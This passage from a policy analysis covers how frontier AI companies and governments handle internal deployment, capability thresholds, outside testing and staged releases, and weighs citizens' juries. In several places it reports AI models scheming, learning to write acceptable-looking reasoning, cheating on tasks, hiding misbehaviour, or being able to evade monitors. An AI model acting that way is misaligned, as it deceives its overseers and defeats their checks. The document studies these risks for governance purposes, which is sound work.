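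Security at AI companies has failed before. AI Frontiers notes that a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications in 2023, and that a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models in July 2025. It argues that to reach the forefront of AI, a rival country would have to steal models before they are released. Maheshwari and colleagues think an internal model is probably no easier to steal than the weights of a released one. These views are compatible, since the theft of an unreleased model could do more damage without being more likely.

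Internal use can also speed up the company's research. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic's staff were on average four times as productive with Mythos Preview. If that estimate is roughly right, a decision about internal use also affects how soon the next model arrives.

Stix and colleagues focus on two extreme scenarios. In one, a company unknowingly lets a scheming AI, one that secretly pursues its own goals, run much of the company's research. In the other, rapid progress inside a company gives a small group enough power to threaten democratic institutions, and governments notice too late. Outsiders know too little about internal use to say how likely either scenario is.

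Milder failures have already happened at Anthropic, where training accidentally rewarded or penalised models for their written reasoning on at least two occasions, one of which affected Mythos Preview. Developers avoid this because a model may learn to write reasoning that looks acceptable, which makes the reasoning less useful for monitoring the model.

There is also a good case for internal use. A company finds many of a model's faults by using it, so delaying that use would postpone finding them. AI Frontiers suggests treating the period of internal use as an "adaptation buffer", in which security firms could use the new model to find and repair software flaws before attackers get access to a similar one. A citizens' jury that recommended stricter limits would have to weigh these benefits too.

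### What the law requires

California and New York have nearly identical rules on internal use, which apply to frontier model developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for companies to comply with the AI Act.

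The deadlines below come from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's final text of the RAISE Act (2026), and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Charnock and colleagues give the EU's deadline for incidents.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, to companies that sign |
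| Reports on risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Every three months, or on another schedule that the regulator accepts | No fixed schedule; the safety framework is due within five business days of its confirmation |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | EU AI Office |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |

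Both states shorten the deadline for reporting an incident to 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most of the incidents that companies must report involve actual harm. The exception is when a model, outside a test, deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A company would have to report this even if the model had never been released outside the company and nobody was hurt.

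The public sees very little of this information. An earlier version of SB 53 would have made companies publish their risk assessments of internal models. Legislators removed that requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The state now receives confidential summaries, which are exempt from its public records law. New York has a similar exemption. Both states will publish yearly reports with anonymised information about incidents, California from 2027 and New York from 2028.

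Under the EU Code, companies run lighter evaluations at "trigger points" they choose, which can include wider user access. They must do a full risk assessment at least before they put a model on the market, and again after certain material changes. Their safety frameworks must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. This duty comes closest to advance notice, but companies can give a range of dates or a probability, and the Code protects commercially confidential information sent to the AI Office.

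### Where internal models escape scrutiny

Kwon and Casper find three gaps in these laws: unclear scope, checks at fixed points, and regulators' dependence on what companies tell them.

It is unclear how much internal use the law covers. Under both state laws, a developer is expected to review its safeguards when it decides to use a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law specifies whether this depends on the number of users, the length of use or the importance of the work. In the EU, the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models apply to models that a company places on the market. Kwon and Casper think the Act would still cover most internal models because, under a recital, a model counts as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Neither the state laws' threshold nor this reading of the Act has been tested.

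A law that relies on fixed checks also works poorly for a model that changes every day. Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses a system in January, then retrains it daily and connects it to new tools throughout February. By March, the system may have quite different abilities. If the company judged each change minor, it has no duty to report before the next quarterly summary. The EU Code ties new assessments to material changes instead of the calendar, but the company still decides which changes are material.

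The lack of information makes the other gaps harder to close. Users, journalists and researchers report a released model's faults, but regulators learn about an internal model mainly from its developer. California and New York receive summaries without the underlying test results. In the EU, a company owes the detailed report on a model only when it places the model on the market. Regulators can ask for more in some cases, but only if they know what to ask for. By contrast, US nuclear power stations have government inspectors on site with live access to monitoring data. Employees can provide some of the missing information. California protects staff who work on the most serious risks if they report them, but New York's RAISE Act has no equivalent protection.

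Even a well-informed regulator needs people to follow developments. When the EU Code came out in July 2025, its lead authors warned in a statement, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, that nobody at the AI Office had the job of tracking developments in frontier AI, and they recommended a unit to do this.

Companies' own rules for internal use vary widely. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, asked developers how they handle broad internal use. One said that outside safety tests had finished only after broad internal use began, while another said it had completed them before. One reported no formal risk-management requirements for internal use, and another reported making the same effort as for an external release. OpenAI said it would require extra safeguards during development for any model that had reached, or was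 likely to reach, its "Critical" capability level, and that it had no model at that level.

The survey also gave companies a list of specific safeguards to tick. Two companies said they restrict access to helpful-only models, and one of them also said it keeps a record of all internal use for at least 30 days. Neither ticked the boxes for analysing every interaction for abnormal activity or for live monitoring of suspicious outputs. Other respondents, including OpenAI, wrote their own answers instead. The answers are self-reported, and the companies' practices may have changed. For instance, Charnock and colleagues cite a 2026 account by OpenAI of how it monitors its internal coding agents for signs of misalignment, meaning the pursuit of goals their developer did not intend.

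### Proposals for disclosure

Charnock and colleagues would have companies report on what their internal models can do, what work they do, which safeguards apply and who is in charge of them. If a company will not disclose everything, they suggest starting with four questions:

- What worrying behaviour does the company look for, and what will it do if it finds some?
- How do the abilities of internal models differ from those of public ones?
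- What safeguards are in place?
- What share of the changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

Ordinary citizens can understand the answers to these questions without much technical training. For example, a jury could discuss whether a human should approve every change a model makes to its successor's training, and how much delay would be acceptable. The answers to the first two questions would also show whether the company had noticed a new danger before customers had access to the model.

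Maheshwari and colleagues want companies to argue, with evidence, that each model is safe enough to use internally. The argument should cover whether a model or an employee has the means, motive and opportunity to cause harm. If a new model undermines the previous argument, the company should send the regulator a new one within 14 days. Quarterly reports would catch small changes that add up. Charnock and colleagues propose a report after every significant change or every 90 days, whichever comes first, but worry that significant changes may be so frequent that companies rush their reports.

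Stix and colleagues would act earlier. They want companies to test a model for scheming and write a system card, a document on the model's abilities and safeguards, before using the model internally. Companies would also set up a board to oversee internal deployment. Selected staff and government agencies would receive the system card. Governments could offer companies energy or better security in exchange. Of the three proposals, only this one would regularly give outsiders information before the decision, though the public would not receive it.

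Companies have reasons to object to disclosing how they use models internally. The amount of compute they devote to internal models could reveal their research strategy, and a sudden rise could push competitors to race. Details of monitoring systems could help thieves, or help an AI system avoid detection. Fear of bad publicity could also discourage companies from examining their own practices closely.

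Charnock and colleagues reply that companies can publish summaries, delay some information, and show sensitive details only to regulators or trusted evaluators. They also point out that outside scrutiny improves security. A METR researcher who spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems found several new weaknesses. Outside checks like this also help because the public cannot tell whether a company's summary is accurate.

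The reply is convincing about regulators, but it helps less with public deliberation, because confidential channels protect secrets by keeping citizens out. Still, a jury on internal use needs only a rough idea of what the model can do, what tasks it has and how closely people supervise it, rather than details of how a monitoring system works. Charnock and colleagues think companies could publish much of what the jury needs in summary form. An organiser would most need to know when a powerful model enters internal use, but that date is harder to disclose because it would show competitors how far ahead the company is.

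### Whether a deliberation could finish in time

The public usually gets no notice before a company starts using a new model internally, and it got none for Mythos Preview. Nobody outside Anthropic can say for certain whether speed or secrecy was the main obstacle to deliberation in that case. The one-day review was too short for any kind of deliberation, but the time between the first worrying signs in training and the start of internal use is not public. If it was several months, a citizens' jury could have finished its work before internal use began.

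Suppose instead that companies announced internal use on the day it began. Citizens could then advise on how to use the model while it was still inside the company:

| Model | Known internal period | Formats that could finish within it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | About 26 weeks | Any online format, or a quick jury; an ordinary jury would miss by a week |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 6 weeks | Online deliberative poll with a standing panel |
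| GPT-5 | At least 3 weeks | None |

Periodic reports would not reliably provide this notice. If a company reports every 13 weeks and uses a model internally for six weeks before release, the chance that a report falls due during those six weeks is 6 in 13, or 46%. More often than not, the company would release the model before the next report was due. The 14-day deadline that Maheshwari and colleagues propose would work better, but a report filed on day 14 would leave only four of the six weeks, even if the regulator published it at once, and a standing panel needs five weeks for an online poll.

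Stopping internal use is easier than reversing most decisions about AI, because a company can withdraw access within a day. Undoing what the model has already done is much harder, since its code may be running throughout the company and its data may have gone into the next model. Reversal therefore gets harder gradually, with no clear deadline. A quick jury that started when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview would have reported on 4 August 2026, when the model had been in use for 23 weeks. That would have been too late to influence those months of work, but the jurors could still have recommended limits on what the model did next, such as human review of every change to training code.

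Regular reports are more useful for a review of this kind. A panel that received a public summary every quarter could compare a company's promises with its conduct, ask why human review had declined, and recommend changes. However, the panel would always be judging past decisions, and the company might already have built a successor to any model that worried the panel.

Under the EU Code, a company's safety framework must describe whether, and by what process, input from outsiders, including governments, influences its decisions to go ahead with developing, selling or using a model. The company could name a citizens' panel there, but it could also write that outside input has no influence.

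## Deciding whether a model has crossed a safety threshold

Under current safety frameworks, a few people inside a company decide whether a new model has reached a capability threshold. They make this decision while staff are testing and using the model, largely on evidence that outsiders see later or never. It determines how closely the company must guard the model and, in some cases, whether it should delay.

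### From test results to sign-off

Anthropic has published the most detail about its process. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, Anthropic says that staff test several saved versions of a model during training and make the final judgement on the version they intend to release. They use automated tests, outside evaluators, and red teaming, in which experts try to get dangerous help from the model. Some of this testing uses a helpful-only variant.

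Each new model gets a system card. Every three to six months, the company also publishes a Risk Report on its models as a group. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, sets out the steps for a Risk Report:

1. Internal specialists assess the risks and draft the report.
2. Colleagues, and usually some trusted outsiders, look for gaps in the evidence and reasoning.
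3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead.
4. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company.

The board and the trust have to approve the report only if the company relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger from other companies' models. Outside review is required when a model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version of the report leaves out important information. Reviewers have 30 days to respond, so their comments can arrive after the decision.

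METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025) compares the frameworks of twelve companies. The OpenAI and Google DeepMind versions below were current at that time, but either company may have revised its framework since.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | Preparedness Framework 2 | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 |
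| Thresholds | Capability thresholds | "High" and "Critical" capability | Critical Capability Levels |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by a Safety Advisory Group | Internal governance bodies |

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also approves the threat models, which describe how a model could lead to severe harm. The company derives its thresholds from these threat models.

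### Claude Opus 4 in May 2025

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than it had used for any earlier model. These safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), included software that blocks dangerous requests about weapons and better protection against theft of the model's weights. The threshold was the ability to significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make and use weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic concluded that it could no longer rule out this ability, as it had for previous models, but it had not established that Opus 4 had it.

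The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force at the time allowed the company to release a model with its ordinary safeguards only if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the safety thresholds. A model near a threshold needed stronger safeguards even if nobody could show that it had crossed.

Eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. The company reasoned that the danger came mainly from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that few employees would be able to steal one. This reasoning may be right, but the company was still deciding how much protection was enough shortly before it had to provide it.

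### Biological weapons and Claude Mythos 5.1

Anthropic now has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to produce a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if a well-funded team could use it in place of a world-leading specialist to develop a new weapon, with consequences on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic already treats its most capable models as if they had reached CB-1, so it now has to decide whether they have reached CB-2. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models.

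It made the same decision for Mythos 5.1 in September, based on mixed evidence. In one exercise, five biologists with doctorates each worked with an expert in using language models. They had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease, a harmless substitute for weapons work. Graders could not reliably tell the plant-disease specialists' plans from the general microbiologists' plans, and the best generalist team outscored a specialist team on every measure. Seven of the nine participants who gave a rating thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

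This resembles what CB-2 describes, because the model seemed to supply much of the missing expertise. But it rarely had new ideas, its yield and dose figures turned out to be guesses, and it made mistakes that only a knowledgeable user would catch. No expert had yet rated any model as equal to a world-leading specialist. Anthropic gave more weight to these failings and concluded that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2, but still applied the expanded biology safeguards it had chosen for Mythos 5.

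### The dispute over automated AI research

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research can be met in two ways. Its models could become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Or AI progress could double in speed, plausibly in large part because of automation, and seem likely to accelerate further. If better chips and methods together normally make training nine times as effective each year, doubling the speed of progress would make it 81 times (9²) as effective in a year.

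The public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a figure above two plausible. METR read the private version and calculated from one of the main indicators that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97.

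*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's team spent 11 weeks on its investigation and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The estimated speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and fell to 1.4 times when the team included other companies' models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the threshold already. Readers cannot check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, saying it could help competitors, as METR's *Independent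 Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 four days later and again decided that the threshold had not been crossed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objects to that decision, citing METR's estimate. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that Anthropic had just told investors it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, reads the evidence as showing that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

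If Anthropic found that a model had crossed the threshold, it would need an outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report covering that model. If Anthropic was also clearly ahead of its competitors, it would have to delay development as needed until it could argue convincingly that catastrophic risk was contained.

### Why tests rarely settle the matter

In simulated influence campaigns, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the targets were simulated people and the test seemed saturated, meaning that models score too high for it to distinguish between them or show how dangerous they are. This is reasonable, but it leaves the decision to judgement until someone builds a better test. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*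 (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) finds that the abilities that matter for AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

Scores also depend on how well the testers draw out a model's abilities. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that some early tests left out basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step. Even the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 occasionally refused a task or underperformed. When Anthropic updated the software for a virology test, the earlier model Opus 5 fell from 0.59 to 0.55, while Mythos 5 rose from 0.56 to 0.59. The company considers these differences too small to matter. But if the threshold had been 0.57, the update would have moved Opus 5 below it and Mythos 5 above it.

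Human judges also disagree. Two chemistry experts rated Mythos 5.1 as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it zero out of four. It is also unclear what result would count as crossing the threshold. Graders estimated that teams using Mythos 5.2 did work that would have taken 15 working days without it. The figure for Opus 5.5, another recent model, was 8.4 days. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2 but wants to know how high the estimate would have to be to reach it. He describes the process as collecting data and then going by "vibes", although he thinks it usually leads to good decisions.

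When measurements are this uncertain, a company may base its decision on whether it can rule the danger out, which depends partly on the model and partly on how much doubt the company is willing to accept. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the threshold for AI research. It conceded that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like, so it published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work.

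### Separating the facts from the acceptable risk

Most citizens lack the technical expertise to judge whether Mythos 5.1 could help design a new weapon, but how much danger to accept in return for the model's benefits is a question of values. Anthropic's policy requires the company to explain whether the benefits justify the risks, and two of its executives decide whether the explanation is good enough. Most of the people who would suffer from a mistake have no say in that decision, and they cannot escape the risk by not using the model.

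A simple calculation shows how experts and citizens could divide the work. Let p be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, M the harm from leaving a dangerous model without stronger safeguards, and C the cost of putting those safeguards on a harmless one. That cost is real, since Anthropic's filters also block some legitimate biology and security work. Stronger safeguards are worthwhile if

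p × M > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently p > C / (C + M)

If citizens thought a missed danger was 20 times as bad as needless safeguards, the company should apply the safeguards whenever the probability that the model was dangerous exceeded 1/21, or about 5%. If they thought the two mistakes were equally bad, the cut-off would be 50%. Experts would estimate the probability for each model, within days if necessary. How bad one mistake is relative to the other varies much less from one model to the next, so a citizens' jury could discuss it months in advance.

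The jury could also discuss who should bear the burden of proof. Under the 2025 policy, a model needed stronger safeguards unless the company could show it was far from the threshold. Under the 2026 policy, a model crosses the threshold for automated research only if the company determines that it has. METR's conclusion that the July models had plausibly crossed the threshold would probably have been enough to require stronger safeguards under the 2025 policy, but it was not enough to establish a crossing under the 2026 policy. Citizens could have debated this change without seeing any confidential test results.

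Experts are not always quick, which weakens the argument. METR needed 11 weeks, almost as long as the 12 weeks estimated for an online citizens' jury. In 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between its full evaluations from three months to six because three months had left too little time for thorough testing and better methods. For the hardest decisions, a jury and a team of experts could work in parallel and finish at about the same time.

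### When vague thresholds bring the values back

The division of labour also assumes that everyone knows what crossing the threshold means. Words such as "significantly" and "dramatic" are too vague to settle this. Before an expert can say whether the crop-disease exercise shows that a model can replace a specialist, they must decide how close a replacement has to be. A cautious expert and a relaxed one could agree on everything the model did and still give different answers.

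The choice of baseline raises the same problem. OpenAI compares the help a model gives novices with the help they could get from tools available in 2021. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example baseline, and the baseline for Google DeepMind's weapons threshold is a world without generative AI. A new model may add little to what people can already do with today's models but a great deal to what they could do in 2021. Choosing between these baselines means deciding whether the public should have to accept the dangers earlier models introduced.

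Anthropic's experience with its threshold for automated research supports the objection. The company reworded the threshold in April and July 2026, and concedes that it has "proven difficult to operationalize". Anthropic decided that the threshold would not be crossed if AI sped up research dramatically but overall progress stayed steady because other sources of progress were slowing down. No measurement could have settled this, because the answer depends on what the company wants the threshold to warn about.

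A jury would therefore have to do more than approve wording such as "significantly". It could choose the baseline, say what should happen when experts disagree, and review past cases, such as the crop-disease exercise, to show which ones it thinks cross the threshold. This would leave experts less room to substitute their own values. But juries could not foresee every case, so the company would still have to decide some new ones quickly or bring them back to citizens.

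Numerical thresholds leave less room for argument about whether a model has crossed them. METR reports that xAI and Magic, a smaller developer, rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks. However, saturation and poor elicitation can still make benchmark scores misleading.

### Whether citizens could deliberate over a single call

The public usually learns of a threshold decision from the system card on release day, which leaves no time to deliberate before release. The company's own time for the decision is harder to estimate. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), ten weeks after the system card for Mythos 5.1. If it began assessing the new model only after finishing with the old one, it had at most ten weeks to decide. An online deliberative poll could fit into that time if the company disclosed the question at the start, so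 the obstacle to a poll would be secrecy. A jury would take too long even with early disclosure.

Outsiders had some warning of the decision on automated research, which was unusual. The August Risk Report described the company's models as of 15 July, and the policy allows at most 30 days between that date and publication. The public therefore had at least 12 weeks before the release of Mythos 5.2, just enough time for an online jury. But for nearly all of that time, the jurors would have had a public report that put the acceleration below the threshold. METR's findings came out four days before the release, and most of the best evidence was missing from them.

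The time available for public review also depends on what the company decides. If it applies safeguards first, it can decide in days and give the public months to review the decision. Should the model turn out to be below the weapons threshold, the company can relax the safeguards, having lost some revenue and annoyed some customers. But if it wrongly decides that the model is below the threshold, someone may use the model to build a weapon, and the company cannot undo that. With Opus 4, Anthropic chose to risk the mistake it could correct. A quick jury that started on the day of release would have reported on 18 September 2025 and could still have advised on whether the safeguards were too strict.

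This precaution is much more burdensome for automated research, because the company might have to slow its own work while citizens deliberate. Anthropic has committed to such a delay only if it is clearly ahead of its competitors, or if all of them have strong safety measures that it has not yet matched. In other circumstances, it promises only to consider a delay.

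## Releasing a model to the public

After a developer has assessed how dangerous a model is, it decides when to release it and to whom. Companies usually announce a model on the day customers can start using it, so public debate begins after the decision has been made. In 2026, however, developers released several models to a small group first, and the US government delayed or interrupted the release of others. In these cases the public had more time, though rarely enough for a citizens' jury.

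### How often new models come out

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. That averages about nine releases every ten weeks, or 15 in the 17 weeks a quick citizens' jury takes. The count includes small models as well as flagships. The average probably understates the current pace, because the companies released few models in the early years.

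A jury that studies one model needs to know how long that model will remain its company's best. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) list launch dates up to 1 September 2026, and its later announcement adds Fable 5.2. Fable and Mythos are two versions of the same underlying model. Fable has stronger safeguards and is open to everyone, while only approved organisations can use Mythos.

| Anthropic's best generally available model | Release date | Days since the previous one |
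|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 56 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 42 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 12 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | 84 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | 69 |

The first two intervals average about nine weeks, so the 47 weeks between an assembly's first and last meetings would span about five intervals of that length. All seven intervals average 58 days, slightly more than eight weeks. If organisers had begun work on a 59-week assembly the day Sonnet 4.5 came out, the assembly would have reported on 16 November 2026, a week after the seventh successor came out. Including cheaper models, Anthropic launched at least 13 models in that time.

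OpenAI has kept a similar pace. It previewed GPT-5.6 on 26 June 2026 and released GPT-6 Astra ten weeks later, on 3 September. Two more GPT-6 models followed on 22 September, the same day as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

Successive versions of a model are often similar, so advice about one may still be useful for the next. But the jurors would have studied test results for a model the company had already replaced, and could not be sure that its successor behaved the same way.

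### How long outside testers get

Many companies let outside specialists test a model before its release. The testers include METR; SecureBio, which works on biological risks; and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body set up in 2023. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects the published durations of these tests from system cards and testers' reports. Miclchen used Claude for the research and spot-checked the results.

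| Model | Release | Tester | Time spent testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
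| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The EU's Code of Practice describes at least 20 business days (four weeks) of testing as appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. None of these tests lasted that long. The list may not be typical, because companies often do not say how long outsiders had to test a model, and their own staff usually test for longer.

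Testers also can't always use all the time they have with a model. METR received its first version of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, four weeks before the release. It tested for three weeks and gave OpenAI preliminary results on 1 August, which left the company six days to act on them. A tester may need time to set up its experiments, or may receive an unfinished model and have to repeat work on a newer version. Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in AI models, got one version of Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another two days later. It declined to give a formal assessment before the release on 5 February because developing the experiments it needed would have taken too long.

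Later cases suggest time is still short. GPT-6 Astra is the first OpenAI model to reach "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in the company's safety framework. AISI examined whether Astra could evade the systems that monitor its reasoning and actions. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), AISI had limited time and could not complete its tests of the model working as an agent. In the tests it finished, AISI found abilities that could help Astra evade monitoring, but it did not establish whether Astra would succeed. OpenAI ran its own tests and added monitoring, but it released the model before that question was resolved.

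More time would not solve every problem. METR (2026) had unusually deep access to GPT-5.6 Sol, including its unedited reasoning. It tried to estimate how long a software task would take a person if the model could complete it half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted the model's attempts to cheat as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes, and METR considered neither figure reliable. It also warned that ordinary tests before release cannot establish whether a model has merely learned to hide its misbehaviour, because finding out would require deep access to the company's internal systems.

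Independent test results would be some of the most valuable evidence a citizens' jury could have about a new model. At present, testers finish only days before release, if they finish at all. Even if every company allowed the Code's 20 business days (four weeks) and told the public when that period began, a standing panel could not complete a five-week online deliberative poll within it. The panel would also have to start preparing before it had any results.

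### The US government's 30 days

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, created another kind of testing period. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". According to the text in the Federal Register, developers of these models can choose to give the government access for up to 30 days. The government also helps them select "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, to receive the model early.

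The 30 days come before the release to those partners, not the public. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, a law firm's guide, points out that customers may therefore wait longer than 30 days. Just Security adds that the order sets no limit on the partner stage, so a developer and the government might never release a model to the public.

The president had planned to sign an earlier draft on 21 May but rejected it a few hours beforehand. According to BGR, a lobbying firm, that draft allowed the government up to 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted only 14. The length matters for deliberation as well as for testing:

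| Access period | In weeks | Formats that could finish within it |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days (some in the industry) | 2 | None |
| 30 days (signed order) | About 4 | None |
| 90 days (May draft) | Almost 13 | Online deliberative poll or online citizens' jury |

Ninety days is longer than any interval between Anthropic's flagship models since September 2025, so the developers' objection is understandable. The longer period alone would not have let citizens take part, because the order provides for confidentiality and the public might not have known that a review had begun. The reviewers also look mainly at hacking, while citizens might care more about medical advice or jobs.

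The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the voluntary scheme could miss risks if major developers stay out or the review is too short. Most of the large developers soon took part. Lawfare reports that OpenAI agreed within days to give the government early access. By 24 June, the White House was publicly pressing Meta to join OpenAI, Google and others in submitting models (Hale, 2026, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*).

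### From voluntary review to government control

Ten days after the president signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, Anthropic could not reliably tell who was a foreign national, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It later restored Mythos for a small group of approved cyber defenders, then restored both models fully on 1 July.

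OpenAI then changed its plan to give everyone access to GPT-5.6 on 26 June, after the government asked it to start with a small group of partners. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. The think tank argues that the government now decides when companies may release their most powerful models, under a scheme that the government finalised in August but had not published by 13 October. In *What Should Be Done* (2026), the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation also considers the voluntary approval system to be compulsory in practice.

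The export controls use different legal powers from the order, and they do not prove that the government would punish a company just for refusing a review. But a developer deciding whether to agree to a requested delay would have noticed what happened to Anthropic. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and objects mainly to the secrecy and the lack of limits on the president's power.

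In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) until American agencies had tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A US official said the aim was to secure American systems first. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1, which it launched on 1 September, from AISI. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that this was the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model.

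The administration reversed its request within weeks, The Straits Times reported on 12 October (*US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, confirmed that testing would continue but would not promise that the arrangement was permanent (Stan, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, 2026). A British citizens' jury that relied on AISI for evidence would face the same uncertainty, because AISI's access to models depends on the companies' goodwill and on the US government.

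### Releases in stages

A developer can also choose to release a model gradually. Anthropic released Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 only to its partners in a programme called Project Glasswing. The company later recalled that it had hoped to offer models of this strength to all its users once its safeguards could reliably prevent misuse. It released the first such model for general use, Fable 5, on 9 June. During those nine weeks, outsiders knew that Anthropic was considering a general release and that its main worry was misuse.

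OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6 lasted only 12 days, from 26 June until the government gave clearance on 8 July, too short a time for any form of deliberation. OpenAI began the preview because the government asked for it, whereas Anthropic had chosen to restrict Mythos Preview before the executive order existed.

Restricted releases became more common in early 2026. Besides Mythos, GovAI lists GPT-5.5 Cyber and GPT Rosalind as models that went only to selected users. These users gain some evidence about a model before everyone else can use it, and could tell a citizens' jury, for example, which safeguards obstructed legitimate work and whether the model was as dangerous as its developer feared. But they are companies and agencies with an interest in keeping their access, so the jury would also need to hear from people outside the programme.

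One drawback of a staged release is that the chosen partners have an advantage over everyone else while the model is restricted. A small firm with software to protect, for example, may be left without a tool that its larger competitors are using. If the first stage lasted until a citizens' jury had finished, the jurors would have to consider whether their own deliberation was prolonging that unfairness.

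### Delays in Europe

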